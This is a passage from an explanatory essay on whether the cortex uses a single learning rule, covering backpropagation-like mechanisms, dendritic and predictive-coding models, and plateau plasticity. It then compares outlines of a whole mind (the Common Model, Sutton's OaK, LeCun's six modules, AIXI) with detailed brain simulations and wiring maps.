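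Byrnes's view fits the evidence best, because he expects rich inborn behaviour outside the cortex and learning within it. Whether an ability is innate is a separate question from whether it is in the cortex. Burrowing in deer mice is a strong example of an innate skill, but the foster-mother experiments don't show which part of the brain it depends on. The cortex may also have an innate layout without innate knowledge.

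Switching off the cortex of young deer mice before they first dig could connect the two questions. If each species still dug its own kind of burrow, the plan for the burrow would have to be somewhere else in the brain. If the mice dug normally but all species made the same simple hole, the cortex would probably hold part of the plan. Byrnes's theory allows that only if the mice had already learned it.

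## Does the brain have one learning rule?

A cortex with the same wiring plan everywhere would still not be a single learning system if its connections changed by different rules in different places. Cannell's universal learner needs one common rule, and the best-known candidate is backpropagation. For decades, most neuroscientists thought living neurons could not carry it out.

### Why backpropagation looked impossible

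*Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) illustrates the credit assignment problem with a child who misnames a letter. The mistake may come from connections in the visual areas, the speech areas or the areas between them, and the parent's correction does not show which ones to change.

The simplest way to learn is to change one connection slightly, keep the change if performance improves, and reverse it otherwise. Marblestone and colleagues call this "twiddling". Testing each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses once, at one per second, would take about three million years. The brain could instead vary many connections at once and broadcast one chemical signal of success or failure. But each synapse's effect is then hard to separate from the effects of all the others, and Whittington and Bogacz report that such learning becomes too slow as networks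 grow.

Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a connection when the cells on both sides are active together. It uses only information available at the synapse, and a network can use it to learn regularities in its input, such as which parts of an image tend to occur together. But the changes it makes don't depend on whether the network's answer was right.

Backpropagation computes an error for each neuron. The error of an output neuron is the target minus the output. The error of an earlier neuron is the sum of the errors of the neurons it feeds, each multiplied by the strength of the connection to it. Each weight then changes in proportion to the activity of the sending neuron times the error of the receiving one. In the chain from the opening section, an input of 1 passes through weights of 1 and 3 and gives an output of 3, but the target is 2. The output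 error is −1, so the middle unit's error is −1 × 3 = −3.

Living neurons seem unable to do this for several reasons:

- The error travels back through the same weight of 3 that carried the signal forward. Synapses send signals in one direction, so the brain would need a second, backward connection of exactly the same strength. Cortical neurons connect in both directions more often than chance would produce, but not always. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem.
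- A computer finishes its forward pass, stores the activity of every unit, and only then sends the errors back. As *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) notes, this requires two distinct phases and a memory of the first one.
- The calculation uses the slope of each unit's response, but real neurons send all-or-nothing spikes, which have no obvious slope.

The weight transport problem is less serious than it seemed. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) showed that networks can still learn when errors are sent back through random connections. In the chain, a backward weight of 0.5 would give the middle unit an error of −0.5 instead of −3. This error is too small but has the right sign, so the earlier weight still moves in the right direction. A backward weight of −0.5 would push it the wrong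 way at first, but in larger networks the forward weights tend to adjust until the random feedback becomes useful.

Another solution applies identical changes to both connections while letting both decay. If the forward weight starts at 3 and the backward weight at 1, and both lose a tenth of their strength at each step, the difference between them shrinks from 2 to 1.8, then 1.62, and so on. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) objects that this only replaces one problem with another, because two separate synapses must now receive the same change despite noise in the tissue.

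### Error neurons

Predictive coding, described earlier as a theory of perception, can also solve the problem of where the errors are. In this scheme, value neurons represent what is there, and error neurons represent the difference between a value and the prediction of it. Suppose we fix the ends of the chain at their correct values, with 1 at the input and 2 at the output, and let the middle value move freely. The errors are:

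middle error = middle value − 1 × 1

output error = 2 − 3 × middle value

The middle error pulls the middle value towards what the input predicts. The output error, multiplied by the weight of 3, pulls it towards a value that would make the output right. The two pulls balance at a middle value of 0.7, where the middle error is −0.3 and the output error is −0.1. Backpropagation gave errors of −3 and −1, which have the same three-to-one ratio. The weight changes are not exactly in proportion to backpropagation's, because the middle value has moved from 1 to 0.7, but they have the right signs. If nothing holds the output fixed, the values settle at 1 and 3, both errors are zero and no weight changes, so the network needs no separate signal to switch learning on.

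Some recordings fit this scheme. Whittington and Bogacz cite a study in which neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice became more active when what the animal saw did not match its movement. But the standard model pairs each error neuron with one value neuron, and Whittington and Bogacz know of no evidence for such one-to-one wiring in the cortex. The model also sends predictions through error neurons, which more than doubles the number of synapses between input and response.

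Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, designed a circuit that avoids both problems. Cells in layers II and III carry errors, cells in layer V carry representations, and errors travel between areas on a separate pathway. Error and value neurons are only loosely matched, and learning is continuous. To test the circuit, they trained networks to imitate a "teacher" network with the same number of areas, so that good performance required learning in more than the last area. The circuit performed about as well as ordinary backpropagation as they added areas, up to five.

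However, the simulation simplified two of the hardest parts. Max and colleagues used noisy copies of the forward weights as the backward weights, because simulating how the backward weights would be learned took too much computation. They also let error neurons send negative signals, which real neurons cannot do. The circuit shows that errors could travel this way if the brain solved those two problems.

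### Errors and targets in dendrites

Other theories do not need separate error neurons. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, have basal dendrites near the cell body and a long apical dendrite that reaches towards the surface of the brain, where much of the feedback from other areas arrives. In the model from *Dendritic cortical microcircuits approximate the backpropagation algorithm* (2018), the error arises in the apical dendrite.

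Inhibitory neurons near a cell learn to predict the feedback it receives from the next area and cancel it. Suppose the feedback raises the voltage in the cell's dendrite by 10 units and the inhibition lowers it by 10. If the correct answer then changes activity in the next area, the feedback might rise to 12 while the inhibition stays at 10. The remaining 2 units are the error. They affect the rest of the cell and strengthen the synapses that brought in the original signal. One cell can therefore carry both a signal and its error, but only after the inhibitory neurons have learned their predictions.

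When Max and colleagues tested two models of this kind on the teacher task, both fell behind once errors had to cross more than two areas. Slightly wrong inhibition leaves a false error in the dendrite, which the model passes on to the next area. This weakness in the two models does not rule out other ways of using dendrites.

In target-based learning, the higher area sends back the activity that the lower one should have had. In the chain, the output should be 2 and the later weight is 3, so the middle unit's activity should be 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. A backward weight of one third would turn the desired output into this value. The middle unit moves to 0.67, and the earlier weight then falls from 1 towards 0.67 until the input alone produces that activity. The backward connection has to reverse the forward one, and it can learn to do so by reconstructing the lower area's activity from the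 higher area's.

The two approaches lie on a continuum. In Max and colleagues' circuit, one setting controls how strongly errors affect the cells that carry representations. The circuit behaves like backpropagation when the effect is weak, and the cells move most of the way to their targets when it is strong. Max and colleagues cite an analysis by Aceituno and colleagues in which the stronger effect better fitted the activity of layer V cells in living animals.

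The best evidence for teaching signals in dendrites comes from an experiment in mice by Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues, which MIT described in March 2026. Researchers usually do not know which neurons should become more active during learning, so the team decided this themselves by connecting eight to ten neurons to a display through a brain-computer interface. The mice received sugar when one group of these neurons was active and the other was quiet, and they learned to produce this pattern within a week. During learning, the dendrites of the two groups received opposite signals. When the researchers suppressed these signals, the mice did not learn.

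A single broadcast reward signal cannot explain opposite signals in neighbouring cells, so these opposite signals are strong evidence that the cortex can give neurons individual feedback. They do not show where the feedback comes from. Dendrites could compute it themselves or receive it from error neurons in layers II and III. Max and colleagues also point out that the task was very specific.

*Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* used a different task, in which mice licked one of two water spouts after a sound and the researchers sometimes moved the spouts. According to eLife's review, activity in the tuft, the branching end of the apical dendrite, closely followed the sound that indicated the direction, while activity in the cell bodies was more spread out and more often coincided with tongue movement and contact. A pure error signal should follow the mistake rather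 than the instruction, so the tuft probably carries several kinds of information, and error is at most one of them.

### Errors as a change over time

In O'Reilly's theory, which he calls the temporal derivative account, the same neurons represent a prediction and then, about 100 milliseconds later, the outcome. The error is the change in their activity, so the theory requires neither error neurons nor subtraction in dendrites.

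The alternation comes from the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with the visual and other areas at the back of the cortex. According to O'Reilly, it receives two kinds of input:

1. Many fairly weak connections from layer VI of higher areas produce a prediction of what is about to happen.
2. A few very strong connections from layer V cells of a lower area then impose what actually happened. These cells fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and are otherwise silent.

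The pulvinar does not subtract one from the other. It takes on first the predicted pattern and then the actual one, and sends both back to the cortex. If the outcome is stronger than the prediction, the neurons that receive it become more active. Because cortical areas excite each other in both directions, that increase spreads to the earlier neurons that contributed to the prediction. Each synapse then changes according to activity on its two sides:

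change in strength = (sending × receiving activity during the outcome) − (sending × receiving activity during the prediction)

Under this rule, a synapse's strength increases in one state and decreases in the other, so the changes cancel if the prediction was right. O'Reilly showed in 1996 that the rule closely approximates backpropagation in networks with connections in both directions. Whittington and Bogacz raise the objection that the synapse needs a signal telling it which state it is in. A regular rhythm would help, and they consider models of this type well suited to predicting the next sensation, because the outcome always arrives.

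A synapse could also calculate the change without labelling the two states, by comparing a fast average of recent activity with a slow one. Suppose activity is 25 spikes a second for 100 milliseconds and then 50 for another 100. By the end, the fast average has reached about 50, while the slow average still includes the first half and is about 37.5. The difference is about +12.5, so the synapse strengthens. If the order is reversed, the fast average falls to about 25, the difference is about −12.5, and the synapse weakens. Under constant activity the two averages are equal and the synapse does not change. O'Reilly suggests that two enzymes compute these averages by responding to calcium at different speeds, CaMKII quickly and DAPK1 slowly.

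### Testing the account in brain slices

In *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026) tested this at single neurons in slices of mouse brain. In each half of a 200-millisecond window, they stimulated incoming fibres at 25 or 50 pulses a second and injected a weak or strong current into the receiving neuron, so that activity on both sides rose, fell or stayed constant together. They repeated the pattern ten times and measured the connection's strength for more than half an hour.

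The table compares the results with two predictions. The Hebbian prediction multiplies the firing rates of the sending and receiving neurons in each half and adds the two products, assuming that the receiving neuron fired at the intended rate.

| Spikes per second in the two halves | Hebbian total | Fast average minus slow | Strength 30 to 35 minutes later (before = 1) | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
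| 25, then 50 | 3,125 | +12.5 | 1.42 | 12 |
| 50, then 25 | 3,125 | −12.5 | 0.73 | 18 |
| 25 throughout | 1,250 | 0 | 1.12 | 12 |
| 50 throughout | 5,000 | 0 | 1.09 | 11 |

A simple Hebbian rule predicts that constant activity at 50 strengthens connections the most, and that the rising and falling patterns, which differ only in order, have the same effect. Instead, the rising pattern strengthened connections, the falling pattern weakened them, and neither constant pattern had a reliable effect. A version of the rule in which weak activity weakens a connection and strong activity strengthens it does no better, because the total was the same in both orders.

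The result is striking but covers only part of the theory. The tissue was in a dish and came from the hippocampus of mice 16 to 18 days old, not from the cortex. Electrodes imposed the changes in activity, so there was no real prediction or outcome, and the thalamus was not involved. The receiving neurons often fired less than intended, though Jang and colleagues think the change in voltage matters more than the number of spikes. They did not measure the two enzymes. Because activity on both sides of the synapse always changed together, the experiment cannot show what happens when only one side changes.

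O'Reilly, a researcher on that study, goes much further. He argues that his is the only theory to meet his requirements at all three of Marr's levels, a conclusion he calls "deliberately provocative". He starts from the success of backpropagation in machines, which he considers unmatched. But that success came from exact backpropagation in very large networks, and it has yet to be repeated with an approximation made of noisy neurons. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) finds that biologically plausible substitutes usually give up some scale, performance, depth or generality. Backpropagation also normally needs many examples, whereas people can learn from one.

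He also argues that the cortex is too interconnected to keep errors and predictions in separate channels, and that recordings of "error neurons" may show only cells adapting to expected input. Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2025) give some reason to doubt this in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*. They report that the pyramidal cells that send signals up the hierarchy are largely separate from those that send signals down, and that one type of inhibitory cell in the mouse parietal cortex carries a strong error-correction signal. They still consider it unclear whether cortical circuits compute differences explicitly.

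### Different rules within one neuron

A single cortical neuron does not follow one learning rule at all its synapses, although all these accounts aim at one algorithm for the cortex. *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning* (2025) tracked individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice as the animals learned a movement. Synapses on the apical dendrites of layer II and III cells tended to strengthen if they were active together with their neighbours, while those on the basal dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron itself fired.

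Takaki Komiyama, the senior researcher, told UC San Diego that neurons "perform distinct computations in parallel" in their different parts. *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity* (Godenzini, Shai and Palmer, 2022) reported earlier evidence consistent with this. After mice learned to fear a sound, the response to it in auditory cortex cells grew in the tufts but not in the basal dendrites.

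This means that synapses in the cortex do not all change by the same local rule. The cortex could still use one overall algorithm, because an algorithm can assign different rules to different connections. The dendritic error model, for example, needs one rule for the synapses that carry the message and another for the inhibition that cancels feedback. To show that the cortex has several algorithms, researchers would have to find that the combination of rules differs between areas, and the motor cortex study looked at only one area.

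### Learning from a single event

Some synapses also change much faster than repeated error correction would allow. Behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity depends on plateau potentials, which are large, sustained rises in voltage that start in the dendrites. It is best known from CA1, the output area of the hippocampus. When a plateau occurs as an animal runs past a spot, inputs active within several seconds of the plateau change strength, and the neuron may respond to that place from then on. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* stresses that the change depends on the time between the input and a gating signal from the entorhinal cortex, which lies next to the hippocampus, and not on when the receiving neuron fires.

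The mechanism is not limited to places. In *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations*, published in April 2026, researchers used light to trigger similar events in single neurons while mice performed an odour memory task. The neurons then responded to odours in a new way.

Layer V of the cortex appears to have this kind of plasticity too. *Plateau potentials are instructive signals for behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* reports that single plateaus, natural or induced, quickly and lastingly changed how cells in mouse primary visual cortex responded to images. *Rapid neocortical network modifications via dendritic plateau potential induced plasticity* found similar changes in a higher visual area as mice learned about a new rewarded image. Rapid trains of ordinary spikes did not have this effect, and inhibiting the region where plateaus start slowed the adaptation.

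Researchers don't yet know how widely the mechanism operates. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* lists its role outside CA1 among the central questions for the coming years. An older rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, may also explain some of the same learning. Under this rule, a synapse changes according to whether the sending or the receiving cell fires first, and the two must usually fire within milliseconds of each other. Dembitskaya, Valtcheva and colleagues (2026), in *Irregular and bursty neuronal firing extend spike-timing dependent plasticity window*, report that irregular firing and bursts can extend this window to the timescale of behaviour.

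O'Reilly accepts that plateau learning is a separate mechanism. He proposes that slow, error-driven learning builds up the cortex's general knowledge, while plateaus quickly adjust the output cells to use it for the current task. Evidence that the fast changes in CA1 are mostly temporary fits this division. But the visual cortex study found persistent changes, and if they prove common, plateau learning would be more than a temporary adjustment.

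### Learning outside the cortex

Other parts of the brain have different problems to solve and different kinds of training signal. In the basal ganglia, dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors, as in the songbirds described earlier. A common formula is:

prediction error = reward received + reward now expected − reward expected a moment ago

Suppose a bell comes before a drop of juice worth 1. At first the juice is a surprise, and the error when it arrives is +1. After training, the error is +1 at the bell, because the bell raises the expected reward from 0 to 1. The error is then 0 when the juice arrives and −1 if it doesn't. This signal suits learning by trial and error, when nobody can supply the right action. But it is largely a broadcast, and Harnett calls learning of this kind inefficient because all the neurons and synapses "basically get only one signal". Both this signal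 and O'Reilly's rule involve change over time, but dopamine neurons represent the error directly in their firing, while in O'Reilly's account no cell does.

The cerebellum receives more specific errors. Each of its Purkinje cells has many weak inputs and one powerful one, the climbing fibre. When a movement goes wrong, the climbing fibre fires, and the weak inputs that were active shortly before lose strength. The error arrives directly at the cell that needs to change, without travelling back through many layers. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* argues that the signal also varies in strength. The exact rule is in dispute. One study found that weakening also requires a second, spontaneous climbing fibre signal, but existing recordings of eye-movement learning do not support this.

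There is also a good reason for the hippocampus to learn fast and the cortex slowly. If someone parks in space 10 on Monday, 20 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, a learner that starts with a guess of 20 and moves all the way to each new value ends at 30, where the car is. A learner that moves only a tenth of the way each time ends at about 20, which is useless for finding the car but a better summary of where the person usually parks. One step size cannot serve both purposes, which is why O'Reilly and others argued in the 1990s that the brain needs two memory systems.

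So the cortex may well have one main learning algorithm even though the brain has several. Marblestone and colleagues expected such a mixture, with backpropagation-like learning in some circuits, simpler local learning in others, and genetic wiring where little learning is needed. But the boundaries between learning rules need not follow the anatomy. Jang and colleagues propose that CA1 and layer V of the cortex both use the temporal derivative rule as well as plateau learning, in which case a single cell would use two rules.

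### Experiments that could separate the candidates

Brain-computer interfaces are the most promising tool for telling learning rules apart, because the experimenter knows exactly how each neuron affects the result. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (Portes, 2022) simulated a task in which neural activity moves a cursor. To learn from individual errors, the brain needs an estimate of how its neurons move the cursor, and any mistake in that estimate pushes learning in a slightly wrong direction. Learning from reward alone needs no such estimate and on average moves in the best direction. In the simulations, this difference was visible in data that a laboratory could realistically collect.

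That method distinguishes individual errors from broadcast rewards, but it does not distinguish among the three accounts of individual errors. Max and colleagues suggest tests of their account. Error neurons should become less active as an animal learns. Adding noise to cells in layers II and III should disrupt learning much more than adding it to layer V, and blocking the connections from layers II and III to layer V should stop layer V from learning. The temporal derivative account gives no special role to error cells in layers II and III, so it does not predict such a large difference in the effects of noise.

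A sharper test would hold a neuron's activity steady. In Max and colleagues' model, an active synapse strengthens whenever the receiving cell is more active than its ordinary inputs predict, even if that activity is steady. In O'Reilly's account, steady activity does not change the synapse. Jang and colleagues' constant patterns come close to this test because the injected current made the neurons much more active than the fibres alone would have. The connections did not reliably strengthen, which favours O'Reilly's account, though only for young hippocampal tissue under artificial stimulation.

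Researchers could repeat the test in layer V of the cortex while a mouse learns a brain-computer interface task. They could use light to hold chosen neurons at a constant firing rate through both the prediction and the outcome, while leaving the feedback to their dendrites intact. If the synapses still changed in the direction the task required, the error could not be just a change in the neuron's own firing. If the synapses stopped changing, and started again when the researchers imposed a rise or fall of the right size, that would directly support the temporal derivative account in the cortex. The researchers could test the other half of the theory by delaying the layer V bursts that reach the pulvinar, since learning to predict should be worse if the outcome arrives at the wrong moment.

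## Outlines of a whole mind, detailed brain models, and the gap between them

Knowing the cortex's learning rule would not be enough to build a mind. A builder would also need to know what the parts are, what passes between them and what each part learns from. Some researchers outline a whole mind as a few named parts and the flows between them, while others map or simulate real brain tissue. Neither group has yet produced a specification that a computer could run, meaning one complete enough that two independent teams would build systems that behave alike.

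### The Common Model of Cognition

A cognitive architecture is a computer program meant to reproduce human thinking in general rather than one skill. In 2017, John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom, who had each spent decades building one, proposed a shared outline. They called it a standard model of the mind, and researchers now call it the Common Model of Cognition. It has five parts: perception, motor control, working memory, declarative memory for facts and events, and procedural memory for what to do in which situation.

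The parts work together in cycles of about 50 milliseconds, each of which selects one deliberate act. Suppose someone hears "What is seven plus five?" Perception puts the question into working memory. On the next cycle, a rule in procedural memory matches the question and requests the sum from declarative memory, which returns 12. On a later cycle, another rule sends the answer to the motor system. A longer train of thought is a longer sequence of these cycles.

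The model doesn't explain how perception recognises the word "seven", or how a child comes to have the right rules. In the model, learning happens gradually and during use, but the programmer chooses the method. ACT-R and Soar, two of the programs behind the model, both fit this outline but would behave differently. In ACT-R, working memory consists of a few buffers that hold one item each, and a single rule fires on each cycle. In Soar, working memory has no fixed limit, and many rules fire at once to propose and compare actions before the program picks one.

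*Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) objects to comparing a standard model of the mind with the Standard Model of particle physics. The physics model gets its predictions from laws of symmetry, which have no obvious counterpart in the mind. Researchers may also disagree about which elements to include, and they have not agreed on how detailed the list should be. Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, question the evidence that cognitive architectures have converged at all. Their doubt is reasonable, because the people who build these architectures read one another's work, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

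### Sutton's common model and OaK

In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (2022), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of learning from reward), outlines an agent meant to suit psychology, economics and engineering equally. The agent has four parts. Perception condenses everything that has happened so far into a summary of the current situation. A reactive policy uses that summary to choose an action. A value function estimates how much reward will follow, and a transition model predicts the situation each action would lead to. The agent plans by trying out actions in the transition model, judging the results with the value function, and changing the policy to favour the actions that turned out well.

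Sutton included only what many disciplines share, so he left out vision, objects, three-dimensional space and language, along with any knowledge that evolution gives an animal. But every learner needs a prior, so his model is general partly because it leaves out choices a builder would have to make. He also acknowledges that the model doesn't explain curiosity or exploration, and that although all four parts must learn, he describes learning only for the policy, and only in general terms.

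He has since extended the model into a design called OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. An option is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, such as walking until you reach the door. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, a summary of one of his talks, lists three special features. Two of them are that every component keeps learning for as long as the agent runs, and that every weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns. Separate step sizes would let one network learn both fast and slowly, which a single step size could not do in the parking example.

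The remaining element is a procedure for building abstractions. The agent constructs a feature of its situation, makes attaining that feature a task, learns an option that attains it, learns a model of what the option leads to, and plans with that model. A robot might construct the feature "door open", learn a way to open doors, and learn that this takes ten seconds and gives access to the corridor. It could then plan a route with "open the door" as a single step.

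OaK is more definite than the 2022 model but still incomplete. According to the blogger galtay's notes on Sutton's 2025 talk, Sutton divided the design into eight steps and rated the progress on each. Some seemed done, others depended on continual learning, and one of his ratings was "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". Continual learning is the main obstacle. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports Sutton's view that the field has needed it for 40 years, because ordinary networks either forget what they knew or lose the ability to learn.

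Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build the design. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". His cure combines the separate step sizes with a steady supply of new random units, which training keeps or discards. He also says that nobody in the field has yet learned a model and then planned with it. Javed limits this claim to models built on abstractions that the agent found for itself, which is easier to defend because MuZero learned a model of its games and planned with it. Sutton's 2022 paper cites MuZero as a sign that the approach was beginning to succeed.

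### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun's outline, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), has six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module scores how bad each predicted state is. The actor adjusts its proposal until the total cost is low, then carries out the first action and starts again. Short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adapts the other modules to the current task.

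The cost module has a fixed part, for drives such as hunger and pain, and a trainable part that learns to predict future costs. This resembles Byrnes's division between the steering subsystem and the thought assessors, and it also leaves open what the fixed part should contain, since LeCun gives only examples. He proposes a way to train the world model but leaves for later work how the configurator would learn to break a task into subgoals, which may be the hardest part of the design. The outline relies on the configurator for this because planning a trip to another city one muscle movement at a time is hopeless.

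### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI has the opposite weakness. Its mathematics is complete, but nobody can run it. Hutter presented it in 2000 in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*. In each cycle, the agent acts and then receives a perception, which includes a reward. It treats its whole history as its current situation, because perceptions rarely repeat in a complex world. If it knew how likely each perception was after each action, it could calculate the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of its life.

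The agent does not know this, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its world. It discards the programs that contradict its history and gives each of the others a weight, which halves with each extra binary digit of length. Suppose only two programs remain, one 10 digits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so the agent treats them as 80% and 20% likely. Action A earns a reward of 1 if the shorter program is right, and action B earns 3 if the longer one is right. Otherwise, each earns 0. The expected rewards are 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so the agent chooses A. If the next perception contradicts the shorter program, the agent switches to B.

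No computer can do this for all programs, because some never finish and there is no general way to find out which. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. With a length limit of 100 digits, it would have to run the 40-trillion-year search described earlier on every cycle.

The definition of AIXI depends on a choice of programming language, because the language determines which programs are short. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice can make the agent stick to one course of action and never explore. The theory also takes the reward as given, so it does not settle what the agent's goal should be.

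The four outlines do not even agree on what parts a mind has:

| Job | Common Model | Sutton | LeCun | AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising the situation | Perception and working memory | Perception | Perception and short-term memory | The whole history |
| Choosing an action | Procedural memory | Reactive policy | Actor | Search over all actions |
| Judging outcomes | No separate part | Value function | Cost | Expected sum of rewards |
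| Predicting outcomes | No separate part | Transition model | World model | Weighted mixture of programs |
| Storing facts | Declarative memory | No separate part | No separate part | The whole history |
| Adapting the system to a task | No separate part | No separate part | Configurator | No separate part |

### Testing the Common Model on brain scans

Of these outlines, the Common Model has had the most direct test against the brain. For *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data* (2021), Stocco, Sibert and colleagues used brain scans of 200 people doing tasks that covered seven kinds of thinking, including language, mathematics and judging social situations. They matched each part of the model to a brain region, with working memory in the prefrontal cortex, procedural memory in the basal ganglia, long-term memory in the temporal lobe, and perception and action in other regions.

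They then used a method called dynamic causal modelling, which predicts how activity in each region changes from moment to moment:

change in a region's activity = sum of (connection strength × activity of each connected region) + effect of the task

If activity in working memory is 2 and its connection to the motor region has a strength of 0.3, the connection raises motor activity at a rate of 0.6. An outline determines which connections exist. The software finds the strengths that best fit the scans, and it penalises complexity.

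The researchers compared the Common Model with six rivals built from the same five regions. In three of them, the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia or the temporal lobe was a hub connected to all the other regions, which had no links among themselves. The other three were hierarchies in which signals ran one way from perception to action, with the basal ganglia at a different stage each time. The Common Model did far better than every rival on every task. *The Structured Mind at Rest* (Sibert, Hake and Stocco, 2022) repeated the comparison with 168 people who lay in the scanner without a task, and the Common Model again did best.

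The method can only rank the networks that researchers give it. Five regions have 20 possible one-way connections between them, which makes 2²⁰, or about a million, possible networks. The study, which Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom also co-wrote, compared seven. Hake, Sibert and Stocco therefore reanalysed the data in *Inferring a Cognitive Architecture from Multi-Task Neuroimaging Data* without choosing a network in advance. They counted a connection from one region to another if the first region's past activity improved the prediction of the second's activity, compared with using the second's own past alone. The resulting network agreed with the Common Model on 22 of 25 possible connections, although five of the 25 connect a region to itself. It had direct links from perception and action to long-term memory, which the model lacks and which could help to store experiences.

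In *Less Than the Sum of its Parts* (2025), Steffen and Sibert found a more serious problem. They tested how well the winning model predicted activity in each region in 100 people doing the social task. The minimum standard was to predict significantly better than a flat line at the region's average. The model met it for 94 people in the perceptual region, 54 in working memory, 45 in the motor region, nine in procedural memory and five in long-term memory. The model met this standard in all five regions for only two people.

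The rival models did about as well on this measure. Averaged over the five regions, 41.4 people passed with the Common Model and between 39.4 and 42.4 with the others. The Common Model still ranked first in the overall comparison, but the data provided little evidence about the two long-term memories that make it distinctive. The basal ganglia are small, deep and hard to scan, so the poor fit may be due to the scanner rather than the theory. A region may also be equally active in all the conditions the researchers compare, which would hide its role.

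### Why a good fit does not identify an algorithm

Even if the scans were perfect and the Common Model still outperformed the alternatives, that would show which large regions influence which others, but not what they compute. In the 200-person study, each region was a sphere 16 millimetres across, which probably contains tens of millions of neurons, and the researchers reduced its activity to a single time series. The scanner took one image every 0.72 seconds, enough time for about 14 of the Common Model's 50-millisecond cycles, so the selection of a rule and the request to declarative memory both happen between one image and the next.

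A diagram of Marr's cash register has the same problem. If it shows only that the keypad connects to a processor and the processor to a display, it fits the register whether the machine calculates in decimal or binary. It also fits a pocket calculator and a door lock with a code. Likewise, a strong link between working memory and long-term memory is consistent with the brain recalling 7 × 8 or working it out from 7 × 7.

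Plebe describes a stricter requirement from the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver. A model explains a mechanism only to the extent that its variables correspond to identifiable parts of the mechanism and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. The Common Model's five regions could meet this standard, but its rules and cycle do not yet correspond to anything measured in brain tissue.

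The defeat of the hierarchies is informative, though, because other evidence points the same way. Granier and colleagues cite a measure on which the mouse cortex scores 19%, where 0% is a randomly ordered network of areas and 100% is a perfect hierarchy. Designs that pass signals strictly upwards therefore look unlike the cortex, but a great many other algorithms remain possible.

### Simulated tissue and wiring maps

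Working from the bottom up, the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland published a simulation in 2015 of about a third of a cubic millimetre of the touch area of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The simulation reproduced several patterns of activity seen in laboratory experiments, including a sudden change from synchronised to irregular firing as calcium levels changed. In 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese colleagues simulated an entire mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on one of the world's fastest supercomputers.

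These simulations are useful for studying how activity spreads, for example in epilepsy. They do not see, remember or choose, because nobody knows what learning rule and training signals to give them. Plebe worries that such projects may reproduce the electrical activity of mature circuits without being able to simulate how the circuits develop. The Blue Brain researchers had to infer most connections from where neurons' branches passed close together. Granier and colleagues report that closeness is not enough to predict a connection, because connections also depend on cell type.

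Wiring maps replace such guesses with measurements. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Its researchers first recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. They then cut the tissue into thin slices, photographed them with electron microscopes, and used AI to trace the branches. The map contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. Neurons that responded to similar features connected to one another more often than chance would predict. Other groups have mapped a column of the mouse's touch area and a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex.

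A wiring map records one animal's brain at one moment. Suppose someone mapped the one-weight unit after training and found that its weight was 2. They could not tell from the map that the unit had learned by halving its error, or that it had been trained on a target of 2, because the map would look the same if a designer had set the weight by hand. Similarly, the size of a synapse roughly indicates its strength but not the signals that trained it.

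How much a wiring diagram contributes to a simulation depends on how much of the circuit is learned. In 2024, researchers completed a wiring map of the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the whole network with simple, nearly identical model neurons and correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and start the fly feeding. That circuit is largely inborn, so the wiring contains most of what a simulation needs. But wiring can be insufficient even for inborn circuits. Neuroscientists have had a wiring diagram of *C. elegans* since 1986 and still cannot derive all the worm's behaviour from it, partly because its neurons also influence one another with chemicals that spread outside the synapses.

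### Applying neuroscience to a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether better data would be enough, using a chip whose workings engineers already knew. The chip, the MOS 6502, powered the Apple I and, in a modified form, an Atari games console. Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had a complete wiring diagram and a perfect record of every transistor's activity, which no neuroscientist has for a brain.

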